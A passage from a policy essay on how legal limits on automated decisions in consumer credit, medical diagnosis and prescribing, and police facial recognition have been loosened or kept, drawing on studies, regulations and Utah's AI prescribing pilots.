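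Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets that the clarification is no longer in the binding text and that the data protection board would get more say over how the rule works. He may be right that this leaves lenders less certain, but applicants are less certain too, since a court could use the recital to widen the contract exception without any change to the article.

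Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The 2016 wording remains in force until the two agree.

### The AI Act's delay

The AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, with an exception for detecting fraud. Suppliers have general duties under the Act, and lenders must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

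The Commission's main argument for postponing these duties to December 2027 was that the technical standards companies need to comply with the Act were late. The original deadline would have been hard to meet without them. But this argument did not concern whether the scoring systems had become safer or fairer, so applicants wait sixteen months longer for protection against the same risks.

Article 22 still protects them in the meantime. A 2023 directive on consumer credit, due to take effect on 20 November 2026, goes further than the GDPR by letting consumers ask for a human explanation and review whenever a lender's assessment involves automated processing, even if software did not make the whole decision. The directive also bars lenders from using data from social networks.

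### America's conditions for scoring

The United States never banned automated credit decisions. In the 1970s, lawmakers were concerned about loan officers, some of whom refused to count a wife's income or asked couples about their plans for children. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to forbid discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 it added race, religion, national origin, age, and income from public assistance.

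Regulation B, which implements the Act, accepts scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". A system qualifies if its developers:

- built it from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period;
- designed it to evaluate creditworthiness for a legitimate business purpose;
- developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods; and
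- recheck it periodically and adjust it when its predictions weaken.

The regulation even allows a qualifying system to use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, provided the system does not count being 62 or older against anyone. A loan officer who relies on judgment cannot give age a score of its own.

Lenders must also tell applicants the specific main reasons for a refusal, or how to get them. Under Regulation B, a lender can't just say "you failed to achieve a qualifying score," but it could say "too many recent missed payments," because the applicant can check that and act on it.

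Scoring spread quickly under these rules. The company now called FICO introduced its general-purpose score in 1989. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, encouraged lenders to use the score and introduced software that evaluated whole mortgage applications. Lenders that wanted to sell their loans then had a strong commercial reason to automate.

### Explaining complex models

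A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor, so a lender can see which ones lowered an applicant's score most. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of factors whose effects depend on one another, which makes it harder to identify the main reasons for a decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer lending, refused to relax the duty to give reasons for lenders that used complex algorithms. In May 2022 it told lenders that they could not use an algorithm if its complexity prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In September 2023 it added that lenders could not simply tick the nearest reason on its sample form. For example, if a card company cut someone's limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

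The two documents restated an existing rule, but they mattered because they treated explainability as a condition for using a model. Their weakness is that a lender can give reasons without knowing whether those reasons are right. Lenders often use separate software to estimate how much each factor contributed to a decision, and different methods can rank the factors differently for the same applicant.

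### What happened to disparate impact

For decades US regulators also enforced a rule against disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy harms one group much more than others without a good enough business reason. If a lender required at least five years of credit history, and 70 per cent of white applicants but only 45 per cent of Black applicants had that much, the lender would have to show that the requirement helped it to predict repayment. It could still lose if another measure, such as a record of paying rent, predicted repayment equally well with a smaller gap between the groups.

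This rule matters especially for automated lending because a model can give great weight to facts that closely track race, even without data on applicants' race or any intent to discriminate. Comparing outcomes and looking for an equally accurate alternative is the most direct way to detect this.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact cases, including those under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In July the regulator of national banks stopped examining them for disparate impact. In November the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, arguing that the Act does not authorise it. Supporters of the change also say the old rule pushed lenders to manage their approvals by race.

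State law can fill part of the gap. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims that included its use of AI. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. Earnest denied wrongdoing. Borrowers in states that do not bring such cases have less protection.

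### Are algorithms fairer than loan officers?

Loan officers had set a low standard of fairness for automated systems to meet. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the Boston Fed examined about 3,000 mortgage applications from 1990, using details on credit history and debts that earlier studies lacked. They found that lenders refused 28 per cent of Black and Hispanic applicants, but would have refused about 20 per cent of white applicants with the same finances.

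In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo studied applications from 2018 and 2019, using data on both the lender's decision and the recommendation of race-blind underwriting software. Credit scores, debts and other risk factors explained most of the racial gap in refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. The two studies cover different places and lenders, and fair-lending enforcement grew in the time between them, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to automation.

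An experiment gives stronger evidence on how well algorithms predict default. In *Rise of the Machines*, Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams studied a car lender that randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans had 6.8 per cent fewer defaults and earned 10.2 per cent more profit. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complicated ones, where one might expect human judgment to help most.

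Automation can also reduce racial gaps directly. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating how they processed US pandemic loans to small businesses. Black owners relied most on automated lenders in places with more racial hostility, which suggests that removing people from the process removed some bias. However, the government guaranteed these loans, so the software did not have to predict who would repay, and most worries about credit scoring concern that prediction.

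### The reply: accurate for whom?

Critics of scoring accept that a formula cannot dislike an applicant. They object that it is based on records shaped by unequal wealth and past exclusion, and that those records may contain much less information about some people than about others.

Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson tested the second concern in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021). They found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their credit files contain less information, a problem that a more sophisticated model does little to fix. In their simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone removed about half of the gap in approval rates. Better data would therefore help more than a human reviewer working from the same limited file.

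More accurate prediction can itself widen racial gaps in lending. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, compares a traditional statistical model with machine learning on more than nine million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. Machine learning predicted default more accurately and would have approved slightly more people overall, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to benefit, and the differences in interest rates grew. Most of this came from the model's greater flexibility in using ordinary financial data, and less from its ability to infer a borrower's race, so removing proxies for race would not solve the problem.

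Pricing is a separate issue from approval. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues studied interest rates on mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The guarantee covers the lender's default risk for a set fee, so if two borrowers pay the same fee, a difference in their interest rates cannot reflect that risk.

In a 2019 version of the study, Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more than other borrowers on loans to buy a home, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 mortgage. The gap was about 40 per cent smaller at online lenders that relied on algorithms than at traditional lenders. The published version found similar gaps at both kinds of lender for these mortgages, and smaller ones at online lenders only for some government-insured loans. People often cite the earlier 40 per cent figure as proof that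 algorithms discriminate less. Even without any prejudice built in, an algorithm that sets prices can charge more to people who are unlikely to shop around.

General-purpose language models can treat similar applicants differently by race, a problem that scorecards had avoided. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen and colleagues gave several models real mortgage applications with randomly assigned race and credit scores. In the main test, Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to avoid bias removed the approval gap. The models are now old, and a lender that withheld race would not reproduce the experiment exactly. But the result shows why evidence about conventional scoring should not be used to approve a different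 kind of system.

### Has the restriction eroded?

There is good evidence that algorithms predict default better than people do, but more accurate scores don't address the concerns of Europe's lawmakers. The French law was about human identity and liberty, and the Commission worried that people would lose their influence over decisions and that officials would defer to machines.

A right to human review could address the Commission's first concern, if people used it and reviewers actually reconsidered the decisions. Lawmakers would need to know how many refused applicants ask for a review and how often they then get the loan. Without such figures, the exceptions of 1995 and 2016 are a compromise between the original concern and the convenience of fast credit. They weakened the French ban, though their safeguards preserved part of its purpose. The SCHUFA ruling has since restored some of the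 ban's force.

The 2025 proposal is a clearer case of attempted erosion. The Commission wanted to cut costs and make Europe more competitive, and insisted it was not weakening protection. But the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679, (EU) 2018/1724* (2026), a note to member states' ambassadors, records that many governments repeatedly raised the lack of an impact assessment, especially for changes to the GDPR that could affect fundamental rights.

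The United States had no ban on automated credit decisions, and the duty to give reasons still applies when lenders use complex models. The retreat from the disparate-impact rule counts as erosion by this test, whether or not the CFPB has read the 1974 Act correctly. The rule existed because a neutral policy can exclude people without good reason, and the studies of thin files and machine learning suggest that this can still happen when no loan officer is involved.

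## How did medical AI come to act without a doctor?

Two older restrictions kept doctors in charge of medical software in the US, although the law never banned it from working without them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, must authorise most software that diagnoses disease, and it authorises each product for a stated purpose. State licensing laws reserve diagnosis and prescribing for qualified people. The FDA has loosened its restriction product by product since 1998, and Utah began to waive its licensing restriction in October 2025.

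### From a second look to a diagnosis

In June 1998 the FDA approved the ImageChecker, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists had to read the images before they looked at the marks, so the software could only prompt a second look. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid extra for such software, and by 2008 radiologists used it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

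The evidence that computer-aided detection helped radiologists was poor. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Constance Lehman and colleagues studied about 626,000 mammograms, some read with the software and some without. Radiologists found 85.3 per cent of cancers with the software and 87.3 per cent without it.

In February 2018 the FDA authorised Viz.ai's ContaCT, software that looks for signs of a blocked large artery in brain scans and sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone. Radiologists still read every scan, so a patient whose stroke the software misses should be no worse off than before. Juan Carlos Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues later tested software of this type at four Houston hospitals and found that doctors began removing clots about 11 minutes sooner with it (*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection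 Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, 2023).

Two months after ContaCT, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which does much more without a doctor. A nurse or assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs the eyes of a person with diabetes. Without a specialist looking at the pictures, the software decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist or screen them again in a year. If it misses diabetic eye disease, the patient may go untreated for that year.

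The FDA asked for a trial that matched this use. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018), Michael Abràmoff and colleagues report enrolling 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre that had better images. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had disease serious enough to refer. The software's sensitivity, the share of diseased people it flagged, was 87.2 per cent, against a target of 85 per cent. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it cleared, was 90.7 per cent, against a target of 82.5 per cent.

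The software still missed 25 of the 198. But about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year, according to the FDA, so for many patients the alternative was no examination. The trial tested the software alone, in the clinics where it would be used, against a target set in advance. This was therefore a justified revision under the test for erosion.

### How clearance by similarity widens a use

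ContaCT and IDx-DR both took the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Later products can take an easier route, called 510(k), if the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety question or make the product less safe or effective. The company often doesn't need a new clinical trial.

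The term "intended use" is broad enough to cover new uses. Once the FDA had accepted software that alerts doctors to a suspected blocked artery, the company Aidoc could present software that alerts them to a suspected brain haemorrhage as a similar product, and it won clearance in August 2018. Clearances for neck fractures and blood clots in the lungs followed. IDx-DR also opened the way for rival eye-screening systems, one of which now works with a handheld camera. By 2018 the FDA had also cleared breast software that shows its marks while the radiologist is reading the mammogram for the first time, which the 1998 approval did not allow.

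Each step is small and may be reasonable, but the FDA compares each product with its predecessor, not with the one that started the chain. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced these chains in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (2023). More than a third of the AI devices they studied descended from devices that contained no AI.

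The FDA does limit this process. When it creates a new category through De Novo, it sets requirements, such as performance testing, that every later product in the category must meet. A company also can't get a diagnostic tool cleared by claiming it is similar to an existing alert tool, because the intended use is different. By July 2025 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of which still assisted a doctor. Nearly all the recent entries had come through 510(k).

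### Replacing one of two radiologists

In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

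| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The first four rows come from Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025), who reported 44 per cent fewer readings and 29 per cent more cancers found. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some would never have caused harm. The better measure is interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, often because screening missed them. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that the interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. That ruled out AI support being worse by 20 per cent, the trial's limit, but did not show that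 it was better.

In Sweden, a second radiologist read mammograms to catch cancers the first one missed, and the MASAI trial measured how many cancers were missed. Swedish clinics that now skip most second readings therefore have good evidence for it. But the trial tested one company's software in one country, and a radiologist still read every mammogram, so it doesn't support removing the remaining radiologist.

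### Sorting patients by urgency

Software that ranks patients by urgency may leave someone waiting for hours if it ranks them too low, and a patient it sends home may not come back. It can still look safe because a doctor is supposed to see everyone eventually.

General-purpose models can do well when staff have already written up the case. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults in the Emergency Department* (2024), Christopher Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4 the notes of 10,000 pairs of emergency patients and asked which patient in each pair was more urgent. It was right 89 per cent of the time. On a subset of 500 pairs, it did about as well as a physician.

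Hospitals have also relied on tools that worked badly. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model when Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Epic had reported much better figures, and no regulator had required an outside check before hospitals began using the model.

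Patients now ask chatbots directly whether they need urgent care. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a product OpenAI launched that January, on 60 cases written by doctors, with 16 variations of each. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52 per cent of emergencies its advice was not urgent enough. For example, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two for a dangerous complication of diabetes. People were already using the product when these outside researchers found the problem. Written cases differ from real conversations, however, and OpenAI has updated its models since.

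### What the FDA stopped reviewing

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from device regulation, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely on the software. The FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly in 2022, generally counting software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. One of the agency's reasons was automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough thought.

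On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed that reading. It no longer intends to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the doctor can check the reasoning. A program that reads a patient's notes and test results and recommends one antibiotic can therefore reach hospitals without FDA review. Software still needs authorisation if it analyses medical images or is used for decisions too urgent for a doctor to check it. The exemption doesn't cover advice given directly to patients.

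The FDA presented the change as removing unnecessary regulation. The agency didn't show that doctors had become better at questioning a computer's advice, so this part of the loosening was erosion. It was also announced non-enforcement, since Congress hadn't changed the law.

The FDA is still deciding how to treat products built on generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to assess their risks before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the makers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate the tools. Giving the makers that responsibility would be a significant change, because the 2016 exemption depends on the idea that the doctor can do the checking.

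### AI companies and medical advice

In March 2023 OpenAI's usage policy barred people from using its models to tell someone whether they had a health condition or how to treat one. OpenAI's stated reason was that it had not trained the models to provide medical information. In January 2024, in the same rewrite that removed the ban on military use, it began allowing developers to offer tailored medical advice if a qualified professional reviewed it and users knew that AI was involved. The October 2025 version loosened the review requirement to "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

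Three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask questions about them. OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, but someone who uploads a blood test and asks what it means may not notice how the answer differs from a diagnosis. Anthropic launched health features for Claude the same month. Its policy also requires professional review for medical uses, but since September 2025 that requirement has applied only to consumer products, not to those sold to other businesses.

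Warnings to users also became less common. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (2025), Sonali Sharma and colleagues asked successive models from several companies the same medical questions. The share of answers that included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor fell from 26 per cent in 2022 to under 1 per cent in 2025.

OpenAI has partly addressed its original reason for the ban. It now trains its models on health questions and tests them on 5,000 conversations graded against criteria written by 262 physicians. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), working with OpenAI, also studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya, where some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their decisions. Those clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than clinicians without the tool.

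But those clinicians knew which facts mattered. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people using a search engine or their other usual sources. The people using the models left out symptoms or misread the answers. Those models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, companies relaxed their rules mostly because of high scores on written cases, which don't show that a patient at home will get good advice.

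### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

None of these products could write a prescription. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to do that, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency in charge of the rule agrees. The office can grant two extensions. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and a video clinic. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company.

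The service opened in January 2026 and covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent health problems. The software also checks a national prescription database, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

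The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) removes the human supervisor in stages, as California's permits for driverless cars do. For the first 250 patients, doctors review prescription renewals before the renewals go to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it has gone. From then on, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

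Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April the board wrote to the state, strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The office replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It let the pilot continue but set up a working group with the board.

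Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two approved. The 97 per cent figure is flattering, because a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

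The software declined to renew in the other 28 per cent of cases, and doctors thought it overcautious in nearly a third of those. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the earlier agreement figures would not apply to the retuned system.

### Nolla Health prescribes for acne

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which software issues the initial prescription. Patients aged 18 or over scan their faces with a phone and answer questions, and the software grades their acne and chooses a treatment. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

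The state lets the software prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. The software must automatically turn away some patients, including those who are pregnant or breastfeeding and those with severe acne. These refusals are called hard stops.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of review by doctors. Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the software prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human.

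### What would each stage catch?

Suppose the software makes a certain serious mistake once in 200 patients, and doctors recognise it whenever they see it. The chance that doctors will find at least one such mistake in n reviewed cases is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Stage | Cases reviewed | Chance of seeing the mistake at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, stage 1 | 100, before the patient gets the prescription | 39% |
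| Nolla, stage 2 | 400, afterwards | 87% |
| Nolla, stage 3 | 10% each month | 39% per 1,000 patients |
| Doctronic, phase 1 | 250, before the pharmacy gets the renewal | 71% |
| Doctronic, phase 2 | 1,000, afterwards | 99% |
| Doctronic, phase 3 | 5–10% each month | 22–39% per 1,000 renewals |

Nolla's first stage, the only one in which a doctor can stop the prescription, will therefore probably finish without anyone seeing the mistake. Doctors will probably see it in the second stage, but only after a patient has received the prescription. In the third stage, doctors review a 10 per cent sample, so they will see nine in ten mistakes only if the patient reports a problem or asks for help. Doctors must review 598 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake, and with a 10 per cent sample that takes nearly 6,000 patients. These estimates assume that reviewers catch every mistake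 in the cases they review, but real reviewers miss some.

Doctronic's numbers look better, but they combine results for very different drugs. If only ten of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner, doctors learn little about blood thinners from phase 1. The state has since fixed this by requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of drugs before doctors stop approving them in advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms. Sources disagree about phase 2. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check only 10 per cent of cases, while the published agreement requires them to check all 1,000. Checking only 100 would cut the chance of seeing the mistake from 99 to 39 per cent.

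### Does a pilot advance on results or on numbers?

To move to the next stage, Nolla must reach 95 per cent agreement with doctors, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The state also requires that the software never miss a hard stop.

These targets can stop a system that is often wrong, but not one with rare, serious faults. Software that makes a grave mistake once in 200 patients can still agree with doctors 99.5 per cent of the time. The absence of adverse events in stage 1 proves little, because doctors are there to block bad prescriptions.

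Doctronic's published agreement sets the number of cases and lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no pass marks. The state must also approve the move to phase 2 and could refuse because of poor results, but outsiders can't tell in advance what would count as poor. A third company, Legion Health, has to reach more than 98 per cent agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall short of both Legion Health's and Nolla's pass marks, though the companies may count agreement differently.

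### Access against safety

According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, at least part of 24 of Utah's 29 counties has a shortage of primary care doctors. People who run out of refills may stop taking their medicine. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. Software that works at night, in several languages and for little money could help some of those people.

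Supporters add that the software should be compared with what doctors actually do. Doctors often renew a prescription without speaking to the patient, so a program that asks about side effects every time might be more careful. This is a good argument for automating renewals, but a weaker one for initial prescriptions, where nobody has yet made the diagnosis.

About three months into the pilot, the office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential vulnerabilities.

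*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, who described the renewal pilot as "giving something that is not human a medical license". Bressman and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but they want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train for years and pass examinations before they may prescribe alone. By comparison, 100 acne patients is a short training period, although the software has to learn only one small part of a doctor's job.

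The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the case for access is strongest for common, stable conditions in places without doctors, and the risk is usually lowest in those cases too. The need for access doesn't explain why a pilot has to advance after 100 patients instead of 600, particularly since patients also get their prescriptions during the supervised stage.

### Has Utah's licensing rule eroded?

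Licensing laws exist so that whoever prescribes is competent and answers for mistakes. Utah has met the second aim fairly well. Every prescription goes out under a named doctor's licence, companies must have malpractice insurance or cover the risk themselves, and patients can still sue. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from disclaiming liability in its terms of service.

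When the state signed with Doctronic, it wasn't yet clear whether the software was competent. The company's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the software's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99 per cent of cases. But urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug. The state kept a doctor's approval in place while it collected evidence on the actual task, as the test for a justified revision requires.

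The pilots weaken the rule only if doctors stop approving prescriptions before the evidence is good enough. Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after launch, which suggests that the state is not rushing. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the programme has grown to include at least five health companies, and that two of Utah's big health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The office writes of riskier uses that "nothing is excluded forever", but it promises to demand more evidence for them.

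If the pilots reach their final stage, a doctor's name will still be on every prescription, but in about nine cases out of ten that doctor will not have looked at it.

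## What happened to the bans on police facial recognition?

The rules on lending and medicine mostly set conditions on the use of AI. Several American cities went further with facial recognition and banned their police from using it.

Facial recognition software measures the features of a face in one image and looks for similar faces in a database. Police mostly use it after a crime, to compare a still from a security camera with mugshots or driving-licence photos. Live facial recognition checks everyone who walks past a camera against a watch list within seconds.

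San Francisco passed the first city ban on 14 May 2019 (Mehrotra, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, 2019). Its Board of Supervisors concluded that the technology's danger to civil rights outweighed its claimed benefits, and that it threatened people's ability to live without constant government monitoring. Berkeley followed that autumn. The proposal for its ban cited an earlier city law that treated surveillance technology in general as "inherently dangerous to civil liberties" (City of Berkeley, *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99*, 2019). By the end of 2021, about two dozen state and local governments had restricted facial recognition, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (*U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises*, 2022).

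### Three companies stop selling

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies announced halts within four days.

| Company | What it stopped | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | Offering "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software | No end date |
| Amazon, 10 June | Police use of its Rekognition software, though groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children could continue | One year |
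| Microsoft, 11 June | Sales to US police departments | Until there is a national law |

Amazon hoped that a one-year halt to police use of its facial recognition "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", according to AWSInsider (2020). Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the halt indefinitely (ACLU of Washington, 2021). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said that his company's halt would last until there was a national law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and there is still no such law.

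In its letter to Congress, IBM (2020) gave up only "general purpose" facial recognition software, and it kept supporting existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. In 2023 it signed a contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics system that includes face matching. IBM said this was consistent with the letter because the system was not general-purpose.

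Police also had plenty of other suppliers during the halts. Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos taken from social media, kept selling to them, as did Idemia and Motorola Solutions.

### Virginia's one-year ban

The Virginia General Assembly's *VA HB2031* (2021) barred local police from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it. The ban took effect on 1 July 2021 and did not cover the state police. Delegate Lashrecse Aird, who was behind the bill, said that the databases had misidentified people on a large scale, particularly Black and brown people, and that citizens should know about and control what their police use, according to PW Perspective's *Virginia lawmakers ban police use of facial recognition*.

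On 10 March 2022, Virginia legislators voted to replace the state's ban on police facial recognition, starting that July. Several said they had always seen the ban as a pause while they studied the technology, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022).

Supporters of the change relied heavily on arguments about crime. They cited a serial murderer known as the "shopping cart killer" and a murder at a cash machine in Falls Church, according to *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) by the Security Industry Association, a trade group that lobbied for the bill. The sponsor, Senator Scott Surovell, said that police in Fairfax County had run more than 12,000 searches before the ban, and that courts could not handle that many if each needed a warrant (Pope, 2022). He also argued that police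 line-ups are wrong 40 per cent of the time (WVTF, 2022).

Companies had little say in the 2021 ban and prepared better for 2022. Clearview hired six lobbyists, according to a Virginia Mercury report cited by Biometric Update. The US Chamber of Commerce also wrote in support. Aird, who had left office by then, told Reuters that the companies wanted a model they could use to defeat bans across the country.

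The new law, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), lists fourteen permitted purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a missing person or a body. Police may not use the software to track an identified person through public places in real time, and may not cite a match as grounds for a warrant. An operator who runs an unauthorised search commits a misdemeanour and loses their job after a second offence. The law loosened the rules for local forces but tightened them for the state police by putting them under the same kind of limits.

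The main safeguard against misidentification is a requirement that software score at least 98 per cent "true positives", with little variation between demographic groups, on a relevant dataset in trials by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory. But true positives measure only how often the software finds someone who is in the database.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the database contains the culprit's photo in 600 of them. Software that just meets the standard finds 588 of those culprits. In the other 400 searches, every possible match is an innocent person, and the software may still return whoever looks most similar. The 98 per cent score doesn't cover those 400 searches, which are the most likely to put the wrong person under suspicion. The requirement of little variation between groups might address part of the problem, but the law doesn't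 set a maximum rate of false matches.

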